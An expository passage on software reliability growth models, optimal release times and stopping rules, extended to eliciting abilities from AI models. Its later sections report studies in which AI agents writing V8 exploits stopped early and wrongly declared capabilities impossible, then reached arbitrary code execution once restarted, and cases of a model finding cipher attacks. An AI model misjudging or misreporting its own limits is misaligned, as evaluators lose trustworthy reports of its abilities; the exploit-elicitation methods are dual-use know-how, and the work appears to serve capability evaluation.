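Releasing at any time between about 17,000 and 26,000 hours raises the expected cost by at most 5 per cent above the minimum, so a team does not need to release at exactly t*.

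Each tenfold increase in the extra cost of a field fault adds ln 10/b, or about 16,500 hours, to t*. The first such increase reduces the expected number of faults left from 7 to 0.7. Doubling a at the original cost adds about 5,000 hours and leaves that number at 7.

Tandem actually stopped testing at 10,000 hours. By this formula, that was the cheapest time to stop if finding a fault in the field rather than in testing added a cost equal to that of about 217 hours of testing. If the added cost was less than that of 54 hours, Tandem should not have tested at all. A manager who finds it hard to put a price on a field fault could instead use the formula to calculate the price implied by the planned release date, and judge whether it is believable.

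The optimal release time also depends on the choice of curve. On the logarithmic curve through the same point, with θ = 0.02, the intensity falls to the stopping level of one fault per 1,000 hours after about 48,400 hours. A tenfold rise in the extra cost delays release to about 498,000 hours.

### Adding a required reliability

A customer may insist on a minimum reliability even if the cheapest release would fall short of it. Yamada and Osaki (1985), in *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, therefore looked for the lowest cost among the release times that meet a reliability target. Reliability here means the probability of no failure in the next x hours, which for a Poisson process is

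R = e^(−(m(t + x) − m(t)))

In the Goel–Okumoto model the expected number of failures in those x hours is m(x)e^(−bt). Setting R equal to the target R₀ gives the earliest acceptable release:

t₁ = (1/b) ln(m(x)/ln(1/R₀))

The team should release at t* or t₁, whichever is later. With Tandem's figures, a 90 per cent chance of running 100 hours without failure requires about 20,500 hours of testing. This is slightly less than t*, so the release time stays at t*. A 95 per cent chance requires 25,700 hours and adds about 1,300 to the cost. A 90 per cent chance of running 1,000 hours without failure requires 36,600 hours of testing.

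*Nonhomogeneous software error detection rate model* (Yamada, Narihisa and Ohtera, 1986) works through a case with two kinds of fault. It uses a record of 26 failures and assumes that 90 per cent of the faults are easy to find and 10 per cent are hard. A day of testing costs 1 unit. An easy fault costs 1 unit to fix in testing and 50 in use, and a hard one costs 2 and 100. Expected cost is lowest with release at 420 days, but a 90 per cent chance of ten days without failure requires 520 days of testing. The extra 100 days raise the expected cost only from 684 to 704, because fixing faults in testing rather than in use saves most of what the extra testing costs.

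### Extensions

Most later models keep this structure and change one of the prices or the curve.

Delay penalties raise c₃. In *Optimal Release Policies of Software System with Scheduled Delivery Time* (1986), the penalty is proportional to the delay, so each hour after the due date costs c₃ + p. Suppose Tandem's release had been due at 15,000 hours. With p = 1, the best release time would be about 16,000 hours, with 14 faults left. With p = 2, it would be the due date, because testing saves more than it costs until then but not afterwards. Koch and Kubat (1983), in *Optimal Release Time of Computer Software*, argued for counting costs and benefits to the whole company instead of minimising one division's repair costs, which was the usual practice. The same reasoning can favour an early release, as *Optimal Software Development* finds that a firm facing strong competition may do better to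 ship early with more errors.

A *warranty* splits c₂ in two. Nam and Kim (2010), in *The Software Reliability Growth Models for Software Life-Cycle Based on NHPP*, charge c_w for a fault that appears during a warranty of length w, and c_L for one that appears later in the product's life L, both measured from release. With perfect repairs, c₂ in the formula for t* becomes

c_w(1 − e^(−bw)) + c_L(e^(−bw) − e^(−bL))

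This is the sum of the two prices, each weighted by the chance that a remaining fault appears in that period. With Tandem's b, a warranty of 5,000 hours and a life of 20,000 hours, the weights are 0.50 during the warranty and 0.44 after it. The other 6 per cent of the remaining faults never appear, so they cost nothing.

*Imperfect repair* stretches the curve. If each repair introduces β new faults on average, the intensity is ab · e^(−(1−β)bt), and

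t* = (1/((1 − β)b)) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

With β = 0.1 and the same a and b, testing should last about 11 per cent longer. But a team that takes its parameters from a fitted curve would get the same release time as before. The new curve is also a Goel–Okumoto curve, with total a/(1 − β) and rate (1 − β)b, and only those two quantities can be estimated from failure times. Nam and Kim report an estimate of 0.134 for β from failure times, but any other value would have fitted the data equally well. A team would need its repair records to estimate β.

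*Varying effort* matters when a project has, say, few testers in the first weeks and many later. Huang and Lyu charge c₃ per unit of effort and make m depend on the effort spent so far. The formula then gives the best total effort, and the staffing plan determines when the team reaches it.

They also consider buying a new testing tool partway through. If it raises the number of faults found by a fraction P and adds c₄ to the cost of each unit of effort, the team should stop when the intensity falls to

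(c₃ + c₄)/((1 + P)(c₂ − c₁))

In their example, on a database program with 328 recorded faults, the tool cost 1,000 to adopt and raised the cost of effort from 100 to 110 per unit. With P = 0.10, the tool found 10 per cent more faults, which offset the 10 per cent rise in the cost of effort, so the release date stayed close to week 24. The expected total cost fell from 4,720 to 4,131. With P at 0.06 or less, the tool cost more than it saved.

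*Patching after release* lowers c₂ if one update can repair every customer's copy cheaply. At Tandem's figures, cutting the extra cost of a field fault from 1,000 to 100 would bring the release forward from 20,900 hours to 4,400 and leave 72 faults for users to find. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, by Saxena, Kumar and colleagues, combines patching with a warranty, varying effort and a delay cost that grows with the square of the release time. That delay cost leaves no simple formula for the optimum, so they searched for it by computer. In their example, the firm releases after about 21 weeks with 166 of an estimated 571 faults remaining, and users find 127 of these before a patch arrives two weeks later.

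That example is weak evidence for early release. Under the paper's equations and values, users would find about 3 faults in those two weeks, not 127. The estimated total is also doubtful, because Huang and Lyu, who used the same record, report that long further testing had brought the count to only 358.

### Unequal costs, uncertain parameters and faults that stay

The formula assigns the same cost to every missed fault. At Tandem, fault severity ranged from what customers could tolerate indefinitely to what they could not tolerate at all. An average cost would be enough if costly faults were as easy to find as cheap ones. When they are harder to find, they make up a growing share of the faults that remain. In the example by Yamada and colleagues, hard-to-find faults were 10 per cent of the total at the start and, according to the fitted curve, nearly half of those remaining at day 420.

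Rare, expensive faults can also make the average cost misleading. Suppose 99 field faults in 100 cost an extra 1,000 and the other costs an extra million. The average is then about 11,000, which adds 17,200 hours to Tandem's best release time. But a team whose previous release had 34 field faults would have a 71 per cent chance of having seen no million-cost fault, in which case it would probably use 1,000 as the average. Yoo, Lee and Park (2011), in *Determination of Optimal Software Release Time Based on Number of Errors*, separate major faults from minor ones and end the test after a set number of major faults. This helps only if testers find enough major faults to count.

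The formula also treats a and b as known, although early estimates of both can be very inaccurate. Nagaraju and Fiondella checked how much this matters on a record of 397 faults, assuming costs of $100 for a fix in testing, $15,000 for a fix in use and $20 per unit of testing time. They fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to the complete record, which no team could do in time to act on it, and obtained a release time of about 60,100. They then calculated what each release time would actually have cost. The cheapest was about 79,400, at $1.92 million, compared with $1.99 million for the release time from the formula.

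An error of a quarter in the release time therefore raised the cost by only 4 per cent, as expected with a shallow minimum. The curve's estimate of the cost itself, $1.71 million, was less accurate. The comparison assumes that the program had no faults beyond the 397. Any others would have raised the true cost and might have justified a longer test. A team that refits the curve during the test and acts on each new estimate faces larger errors.

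Finally, the basic model charges for each field fault once, as if someone repaired it the first time it caused a failure. Nam and Kim's second policy drops this assumption and keeps the failure intensity constant after release. A remaining fault then causes bL failures on average over a life of L hours. With a single price c₂ for each failure and perfect repairs during testing, the best release time becomes

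t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂bL − c₁)/c₃)

If the life of Tandem's program is equivalent to 100,000 hours of testing, each fault left in it would cause about 14 failures. With c₁ = 100 and c₂ = 1,100, which keeps the difference at 1,000, the expected cost is then lowest after about 40,500 hours of testing. This is nearly twice as long as before, and the expected number of faults left at that point is about 0.5.

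### The price of a missed ability

For an AI model, c₁ would be the cost of dealing with an ability found before release, such as by adding safeguards, and c₂ the cost if users find it first. A single value of c₂ would be badly wrong, because many missed abilities are harmless or useful, while one that helps an attacker could cost more than all the others combined. Evaluators could apply the formula to dangerous abilities alone, but they would have found few of those, so a and b would be even more uncertain. Whether a later repair is possible depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict a newly discovered ability for all users at once, which works like a patch and favours an earlier release. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people hold copies that it cannot change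 or recall, so the ability stays available in those copies and the cost can recur with every misuse, as in Nam and Kim's second policy. The formula still gives a finite testing time, since each tenfold rise in cost adds only about 2.3/b units of effort, but it covers only abilities that the current testing method can reveal.

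## Stopping rules that update as testing proceeds

The formula for t*, the cheapest release time, requires the expected total a and the discovery rate b. Researchers have often estimated both from a complete failure record and then calculated when the team should have released. Nagaraju and Fiondella point out that this date has usually passed by the time the record is complete, so nobody can act on it. A stopping rule has to work during the test, using only the faults found so far.

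### What the count implies about the rest

Starr (1974) solved an early version of the problem, which Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, describes in terms of fishing. A lake holds a known number of fish, the time needed to catch each one follows an exponential distribution, and every hour of fishing costs the same. The best policy is to leave when too few fish remain to pay for another hour. In a program with N faults, of which testers have found n, a further hour should reveal about b(N − n) more, and each saves c₂ − c₁. The team should therefore stop once

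N − n ≤ c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁))

This is a *look-ahead rule*, which depends only on the cost and gain of the next short stretch of testing. It is optimal here because the number of faults left can only fall, so if the next hour is not worth its cost, no later hour will be either.

At the prices used earlier for Tandem's first release, the stopping level is about 7 remaining faults. A team that knew the total was 133 would stop at the 126th fault. That would take about 20,600 hours on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,500 hours.

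No team knows the total, and Ferguson shows that the best kind of rule depends on what it does know:

| Known before the test, besides b | Expected number left after n faults and effort t | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total, N | N − n | At a set number of faults |
| Only the average total, a | a · e^(−bt) | At a set time |
| Neither | about n/(e^(bt) − 1) | Depends on both n and t |

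A release date fixed in advance is optimal in the second case because the number of faults found gives no information about the number left. In the third case it does, so the best release date depends on how many faults have been found. Suppose a team planned to release Tandem's program at 20,900 hours, expecting to have found 126 faults by then, but has found 150. About 8.6 faults probably remain, so the team should test for roughly another 1,300 hours. If the team were instead on course to find only 60 faults by 20,900 hours, it should have stopped at about 15,600 hours.

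Ross (1985), in *Software Reliability*, studied a test in which the team runs a program on randomly chosen problems and removes the error behind each failure. He proposed a way to estimate the error rate during the test and a rule for declaring the program ready. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, does not regard Ross's approach as a formal decision analysis and lists Dalal and Mallows among the first to provide one. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the two approaches can lead to the same decision if the team sets its target error rate at the cost-minimising intensity, c₃/(c₂ − c₁).

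### The Dalal–Mallows rule

Dalal and Mallows (1988) asked when to stop if the loss is

L = c₃t − (c₂ − c₁)n + c₂N

This is the cost from the release-time formula, with actual fault counts in place of expected ones. The last term is the same no matter when the team stops testing. The cost of testing can include the lost opportunity of an earlier release, and it need not increase linearly with time.

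For exponential discovery times with a known b, their rule is to stop as soon as

(c₃/(c₂ − c₁)) · (e^(bt) − 1)/b ≥ n

The left-hand side depends only on time and prices, so the team can draw it as a curve before the test begins. It then plots the number of faults found on the same chart and stops when the two lines cross.

By effort t, testers should have found a share F = 1 − e^(−bt) of the faults. If they have found n, the total is probably about n/F, which leaves n/(e^(bt) − 1). Another hour of testing should reveal b times that number, and each fault found saves c₂ − c₁. The rule is to stop when the hour's saving falls to its cost, c₃. The estimated number of faults left is then c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁)), as in the fixed formula, because both methods stop when one more hour costs as much as it saves. The rule differs in estimating the total from the data instead of assuming it.

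Dalal and Mallows began with the gamma–Poisson prior for the total, under which the expected number of faults left is (α + n)(1 − F)/(β + F). When n is much larger than α, and F much larger than β, this is close to n(1 − F)/F, which does not depend on the prior. They showed that the result also holds for other distributions of the total if testers find many faults before stopping. With only three faults found and F at 0.75, the estimate without a prior is 1.0 fault left, but the two confident priors used earlier give 1.9 and 0.3. With 989 faults found and F at 0.79, a prior equivalent to finding ten faults in 1 per cent of a complete search changes the estimate by less than one fault.

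Small counts cause a further difficulty because each new fault raises the estimate of how many are left. A team that has just reached the stopping level may find another fault and be above it again. Ferguson notes that a look-ahead rule can therefore be improved, since it ignores what the team might learn by continuing. The exact solution is complicated, according to Soyer, which is why Dalal and Mallows supplied the approximation for large counts. They later worked out the structure of the exact policy in *When to Stop Testing Software?* (1992).

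### A simulated test

Höhle (2016), in *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, tried the rule on an artificial program with 1,250 faults and a true b of 0.02 per day. He assumed that finding a fault before release saves a fifth of a day's testing, so the team should stop when it expects to find fewer than five new faults a day. The expected number fell below five on day 82, when testers had found 989 faults. The estimated number of remaining faults was 260.9, compared with a true count of 261.

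The close match was partly luck. Under the rule's model, the number of faults left follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 16. Höhle's estimate of b was 0.0192, and the true value would have given a stopping level of 250 faults. He also estimated b from the whole test period, including days after the stop, although he explains that a real team would refit b every day.

The simulation generated independent, exponential discovery times, so the example shows that the rule works when its assumptions are true. It doesn't test the rule when some faults are harder to find than others or when repairs introduce new faults, which Höhle considers more realistic. He also asks whether a late repair really costs more in an open source package that may have no users; if it doesn't, the rule's optimal choice is to release immediately.

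### When b is unknown

The rule is sensitive to b. Suppose testing has found 989 faults by day 82. If b is 0.015, about 410 faults remain and the next day should reveal about six, so testing should continue. If b is 0.025, about 146 remain and the next day should reveal fewer than four, so the team should already have stopped.

The 1988 work assumes that the distribution of discovery times is known, and *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) calls this assumption crucial. The assumption is reasonable for an organisation that keeps testing similar modules with the same development and testing groups. For other cases, Dalal and Mallows offered two variants. In the first, discovery times are exponential but b is unknown, and the team can combine its data with results from related projects and its own judgement. In the second, b changes smoothly during the test,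 as it might when testers gradually learn the system. The team updates its estimates as data arrive and uses charts to decide when to stop. Dalal and Mallows demonstrated the charts on a large telecommunications system.

Estimating everything from the current test can go badly wrong in small programs. Yen, Banks and colleagues (1998), in *Software Testing*, simulated Starr's rule with estimates of the total, the discovery rate and the average value of a fault. They compared it with six fixed amounts of testing, from 10 to 5,000 search passes. A fault was worth 1 on average and a pass cost 0.005. These are the averages from ten simulations of each program size, for programs in which most faults were either very easy or very hard to find:

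| Faults in the program | Passes under Starr's rule | Net gain, Starr's rule | Best net gain with a fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,380 | −13.9 | 7.6 (100 passes) |
| 20 | 112 | 8.7 | 15.3 (500 passes) |
| 50 | 399 | 34.7 | 40.3 (500 passes) |
| 150 | 1,242 | 113.6 | 111.8 (5,000 passes) |

With ten faults, the rule spent far more on searching than all the faults were worth. This was probably because Yen and colleagues updated the estimates only after each discovery, so a long search that found nothing left them unchanged. Starr's rule beat the best fixed effort in only one of the twelve combinations of program size and difficulty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule, because a team cannot know the best fixed effort in advance, and a bad choice could also be very costly. But Yen and colleagues concluded that the rule's mathematical optimality did not reliably produce a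 practical benefit.

### Acting on the first signal

Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed a real test, the CSR1 record of 397 faults, to see what an updating rule would have cost. They used the costs described earlier, under which finding a fault before release saves enough money to fund 745 units of testing. Starting at 8,500 time units, they refitted the Goel–Okumoto curve every 500 units and recalculated t*. The rule was to release once t* fell below the time already spent testing.

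| Release | Time | Actual cost relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 30,500 | 1.208 |
| After 20 more signals | 40,500 | about 1.05 |
| 42nd signal | 51,000 | 1.003 |
| t* from the complete record | 60,069 | 1.039 |
| Cheapest time in hindsight | 79,397 | 1 |

By the paper's cost figures, releasing at the first signal would have cost about $400,000 more than necessary, with about 110 of the 397 faults still in the program. A team that checks repeatedly is likely to get its first signal when discoveries happen to be slow, because an estimate that is too low triggers a release, while one that is too high only leads to another check. The curve also fit the end of this record poorly, since even the complete data gave a release time well before the cheapest one.

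Waiting for repeated signals reduces the chance of stopping during a lull, but this replay doesn't establish how long a team should wait. The figure of 42 comes from one record and one model, and it was the best choice only in hindsight. If the first signal had come at the right time, another 41 checks would have added $410,000 of testing, partly offset by the savings from any faults found. The costs leave out any faults beyond the 397, and including them would probably make an early release look worse. Nagaraju and Fiondella suggest that a team can be more confident about stopping when t* is far below the present time. A team using that gap as its guide would not have to choose a number of signals.

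The release at 51,000 also left nearly 60 of the known faults in the program, compared with about 20 at the cheapest time. The total costs were almost equal because the additional testing cost about as much as the faults it removed would have cost in the field. A team unsure of its estimate for the cost of a field fault would have good reason to prefer the later date.

*A Sequential Software Release Policy* (Chang, 2004) recalculates the release time after every failure, as if no more data would arrive. If the program reaches that time without failing again, the team releases it. On a record from Musa's collection, one set of costs led to release after six failures. Cutting the cost of testing to a tenth delayed release until after the 52nd failure. Chang chose this approach because a full solution was too complex. The value of another test depends partly on what the team would do with the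 result, so a full solution would have to work backwards through every possible later decision. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) uses a similar model and finds conditions under which looking one stage ahead is enough.

### Code that changes during the test

All these rules assume that the faults were present from the start. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, call the assumption that code is frozen "usually unwarranted". They ran a trial during testing of a large system to which developers were adding a substantial amount of code. The testers found two of their charts useful: the Net Benefit Plot, which tracks the benefit of testing so far, and the Stopping Plot, which estimates how much more testing time is needed.

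New code matters because testers have had less time to search it. Suppose b is 0.02 per day and a program starts with 100 faults. On day 60, developers add code containing another 100. By day 82, testers should have found about 81 of the original faults and 36 of the new ones, leaving 83. A rule that used the same b but assumed all the code had been tested for 82 days would estimate from the 117 discoveries that only 28 faults were left. Testers can correct this by starting a separate clock for each batch of code and adding up the faults expected to remain in each, but they need a record of when each batch arrived and how large it was.

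### Stopping an elicitation campaign

An evaluator who counts kinds of behaviour in an AI model can use a stopping rule that doesn't require fitting a curve. Ferguson describes one by Rasmussen and Starr for finding new species. The searcher continues while the value of a new species, multiplied by the chance of seeing one on the next observation, exceeds the cost of that observation. Rasmussen and Starr estimated this chance from the number of species seen once, using Turing's formula, which gave 0.008 in the earlier example of 1,000 runs. At $5 a run, another run is worthwhile only if a new behaviour is worth more than $625.

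The formula can end a campaign too early. If the first two runs show the same behaviour, no behaviour has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new one is zero and the campaign ends. An evaluator could set a minimum number of runs or use Ferguson's proposed Bayesian version, which gives every unseen behaviour some weight from the start.

Other stopping rules are based on how often each fault reappears. In the simulations of *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing, based on repeated appearances of bugs* (1995), two such rules were more stable across different kinds of program than the others tested. The Dalal–Mallows rule worked well when there were many faults that each appeared rarely. Dangerous abilities may well appear rarely too, but a testing campaign is unlikely to find enough of them for the prior to stop affecting the rule.

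Look-ahead rules are also unsuitable for tasks with a slow start. In the earlier 32-step network attack, a rule that considers only the next million tokens would stop immediately. Ferguson reports that when a known number of fish become easier to catch the longer one waits, it is best to stop only immediately after a catch, because if it was worth starting to wait for the next fish, it is worth waiting until it is caught. For a long task, an evaluator would therefore need to compare the cost of a whole attempt with its chance of success.

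## Jumps in the discovery rate when the method of testing changes

Dalal and Mallows allowed the discovery rate b to change smoothly as testers learned a system. The rate can also change abruptly when a team gets a new tool, adds testers or starts testing a different part of the program. The amount of testing effort at which this happens is called a *change point*, written τ. *Cost optimization of a software reliability growth model with imperfect debugging* (Jain, Manjula and Gulati, 2014) lists the testing strategy, the running environment and the allocation of resources among the causes.

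A curve fitted before a change point may lose some or all of its usefulness afterward, depending on what changed. A new method may find the same faults faster, or it may find faults that the old method would never have found.

### A change in the rate

Suppose testers find each fault at rate b₁ up to τ and at rate b₂ afterwards, while the total a stays the same. The Goel–Okumoto curve becomes

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁t)) for t up to τ

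m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁τ − b₂(t − τ))) for t after τ

*A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023) traces this version to work by I. P. Chang in 1997. At τ, the failure intensity jumps by a factor of b₂/b₁, but the number of faults found does not jump. If Tandem's testers had doubled b after the 10,000 hours of the first release, the intensity would have risen from 4.6 to 9.2 faults per 1,000 hours. At the prices used earlier, the cheapest release time would have moved from 20,900 hours to about 18,000, with between three and four faults left instead of seven.

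In *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, Inoue and Yamada analyze real test data from a Windows program in which testers found 39 faults in 21 days. On day 17 the team changed the tester and added staff. In the fitted model, each day of testing after the change was equivalent to about four days before it, and the estimated total was 39.5 faults. The model estimates that 5.6 faults remained on day 17 and about 0.9 on day 21, compared with 3.6 on day 21 if testing had continued at the old pace. But the model assumes that the total is the same before and after the change, and four days of data are too few to tell whether the new staff also found faults that the first tester would have missed.

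The analyst also needs τ. According to ReliaWiki's *Change of Slope Analysis*, it most likely comes from engineers' knowledge of what changed and when. If nobody knows, the analyst can fit the model for every possible τ and keep the best fit. The usual confidence intervals fail in this case because, with exact discovery times, the likelihood jumps each time τ passes a discovery. *A Bayesian change-point analysis for software reliability models* proposes a way to model an intensity that may change abruptly.

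Searching for a change point will improve the fit, because a model with a change point includes the plain curve as a special case. A better fit is therefore poor evidence that anything changed. Samal and colleagues placed the change point τ at 11.2 in a record of 128 faults over 19 periods, because the plotted curve did not look smooth there. Their model had a mean squared error of 102, compared with 127 and 195 for two other models. They did not try the plain Goel–Okumoto curve, which has an error of about 35 on the same counts with a = 125 and b = 0.17 per period.

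Later work has mostly added parameters. M. Zhao raised the change-point problem for software and hardware in 1993. Shyur (2003) let repairs introduce new faults at a rate that also changes at τ, and Huang (2005) measured time by testing effort. J. Zhao and colleagues (2006) added a function for differences in the environment. *Estimation and Analysis of Some Generalized Multiple Change-Point Software Reliability Models* (Huang and Lyu, 2011) allows several change points, so one model can cover both testing and the slower repairs after release.

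Shyur's model has six unknowns, counting τ, and few test records contain enough data to estimate that many. Samal and colleagues assumed values of 0.2 and 0.5 for the two fault-introduction rates. Jain and colleagues calculated a best release time of 19.9 hours, compared with 26.4 for the Goel–Okumoto model. But they used data to estimate only the rates before the change, so their result is weak evidence about how a change point affects the release date.

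### A change in the pool

New code, or a new kind of test, can raise the total number of faults testers can reach. At first this looks the same as a change in the detection rate, b. Suppose testers have found 80 of an estimated 100 faults, with b at 0.01 per hour, and the intensity then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 faults per hour. Either b has doubled and 20 faults are left, or b is unchanged and 40 are left.

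| Hours after the change | New faults if b doubled | New faults if the pool grew |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 12.6 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 25.3 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 34.6 |

Chance alone would move the count at 50 hours by about four, so the team would need about 100 hours of further testing to know whether the change had moved the end of the test closer or further away.

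The pool of faults grew during the testing of Tandem's second release, for which the forecast was much too high. Wood found that Release 3 was much the same software with some added functions and better performance, and that its testing began in week 17 of the Release 2 test. The two tests could count as one long test, with new code added at about 9,700 hours. According to his weekly figures, testers found 14 faults in 1,640 hours (8.5 per 1,000 hours) in the four weeks before the new code arrived, and 26 in about 1,700 hours (15.3 per 1,000) in the four weeks after.

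Wood used a two-stage method from Musa's textbook. The analyst fits one curve to the discoveries before the new code and another to those after it. The second curve then gives the effort t′ that testers would have needed to find the first D₁ faults if the new code had been there from the start:

D₁ = a₂(1 − e^(−b₂t′))

Here a₂ has to be the total for the enlarged program, or the equation may have no solution. The analyst shortens the first stage to t′, makes all later discoveries earlier by the same amount, and fits a single Goel–Okumoto curve to the adjusted record.

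| | Found in testing | Predicted residual faults | Found in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 2 alone | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| Release 3 alone | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| Both, two-stage model | 181 | 33 | 28 |

The improvement is large, but some of it may not come from the model. The count of 8 was probably too low because so few customers used Release 2, and pooling the releases gave any shared faults a second chance to appear. It is also unclear to what extent the forecast was made without knowing the outcome. Wood writes that he adapted his models during testing, but also that he examined Release 2 because its forecast had been so inaccurate.

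Evaluators of AI models can tell the two kinds of change apart more easily because an ability stays in the model after discovery. When a new scaffold brings out an ability, they can rerun the old prompt a thousand times on that task alone. One clear success would mean that the new scaffold only made discovery faster. A thousand failures would suggest that the ability was, for practical purposes, outside the old pool.

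### A plateau under one method

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times with one prompt and finds 19 abilities, and the fitted total is 20. Another 1,000 runs should reveal about one more. The evaluator then switches to a scaffold that can reach 60 abilities, including the original 20, and reveals each at the same rate as before. Now 41 are unseen. The first 100 runs with the scaffold should reveal about 11 of them, and the first 1,000 about 39. The 19 abilities found with the prompt were 95 per cent of the fitted total but are 32 per cent of those the scaffold can reach.

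The estimate of 20 was correct for the abilities that the first prompt could elicit. The other 40 could not have appeared in those runs, so the record would have been the same if there had been 4,000 others instead of 40.

Something similar happened in a study of AI agents that write exploits, programs that turn a known flaw into a working attack. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two open-weight models 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 to exploit. Each task had 16 graded capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A run could last 2,000 turns, but more than nine in ten ended early because the model stopped using its tools, for instance after declaring the task finished or hopeless.

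Telling the models to carry on raised the average number of capabilities from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Progress then nearly stopped, with DeepSeek gaining 1.57 capabilities per run between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Kang and colleagues defined a stall as at least four attempts to stop within 20 responses. After a stall, DeepSeek made no further gain in the same context (the text available to it) in 96.1 per cent of cases, and MiMo made none in 99.6 per cent.

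Here a discovery curve would wrongly suggest that the pool was exhausted. Kang and colleagues then restarted the model from its own summary whenever it stalled, and told it to record any verdict of "impossible" as unproven. For the 21 tasks that a stronger model had solved, the table gives the share of the capabilities that each model reached in at least one of three runs.

| Policy | DeepSeek | MiMo |
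|---|---|---|
| End the run when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Carry on, with a summary when the context fills up | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Also restart after a stall and relabel verdicts | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Neither model ran arbitrary code under the first policy, but under the third, DeepSeek did so on two of the 21 tasks and MiMo on five. The models' assessments of their own limits were unreliable. After stating in a summary that a capability was impossible, DeepSeek achieved it later in the run 10.6 per cent of the time, and MiMo 13.7 per cent.

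The gain from the last step was small for DeepSeek and seems to depend on combining relabelling with restarts. Relabelling without restarts gave an average of 5.3 capabilities, below the 6.0 for carrying on unchanged. The study covers two models and one kind of target, so the size of the gains may differ for others. It does show that a stall after hundreds of turns can come from the way the agent manages its context.

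*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar case involving AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The target was a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. In the first runs, the model Claude Mythos Preview responded that nobody could improve on the known attacks. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem and need a lot of prompting, and Claude rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more such messages and about a billion tokens of output, it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model had no ability to improve on the known attacks. The comparison was not controlled, however, since the later runs also used far more computation.

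New scaffolds and prompts are easy to recognise as changes in the method of testing. Further training can also bring out abilities. Models trained to reason at length before answering reached the public only in late 2024, so an evaluator who thoroughly tested a model in 2023 could not have sampled the abilities that such training would add. Training can also shrink the pool of abilities by leaving a model unable to do some tasks.

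### Old software and new bug-finders

The same question arises when an AI model is used to test an old program. If fault discoveries in long-tested software rose when AI bug-finders arrived, the earlier period of few or no new faults reflected the old methods as well as the software.

Monthly security fixes in the Firefox web browser rose sharply. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) charts them, and Willison (2026) lists the figures in a post of the same title.

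| Month | Security fixes in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

April alone had more fixes than all of 2025, which had 258. Monthly counts for the 13 months up to January showed no sign of this increase. They stayed between 17 and 31, with a standard deviation of 4.1, slightly steadier than a Poisson process with a constant rate would produce. Extrapolating from them would have given a forecast of about 65 fixes for the next three months, but there were 560. A growth model's short-range forecasts are normally reliable, but a change in the testing method can make even those badly wrong.

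These counts of repairs by calendar month don't account for effort, which clearly rose, as more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla credits both better models and a better harness, the software that lets a model write and run its own test cases. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that an earlier two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws. Mythos Preview then accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single release. Mozilla had built its own harness in between, so the ratio of 271 to 22 cannot measure the improvement in the model alone.

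Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, the AI pipeline found roughly 345, outside reporters found 41, and Mozilla's staff found about 37 with fuzzing and other older techniques. Even without the AI pipeline, the total of about 78 is higher than in any month of 2025, so some of the rise probably came from extra attention or from outsiders using their own AI tools.

At least some of the faults had been in the program all along. One was 15 years old, another was 20, and fuzzers had missed a third fault for years because triggering it required a table with more than 65,535 rows. The older methods could have found some of these faults given enough time, so part of the jump may come from finding faults faster rather than from finding faults that were previously out of reach. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast made in January, because a fault that would take a century to find and one that testers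 could never reach would both be missing from the record.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can finally find them all. The number of defects must be finite, but one month at the new rate doesn't show how many there are. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found them all. Repairs also take staff time, so if the curve in this chart later flattens, the engineers may have been fully occupied.

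Ciphers show a similar pattern, with less data. HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew the scheme.

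HAWK is widely known because it was broken, so it cannot show how often reviewed ciphers fail. Late breaks also happened before AI could find them. SIKE, an earlier candidate, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of 191 tasks, gives a slightly broader view. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each of five models broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes in its harder tier. Confirming an attack can take longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month confirming the AES attack, which the model had found in a week, so a curve of confirmed discoveries would lag behind the discoveries themselves.

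### What a forecast of the next jump would need

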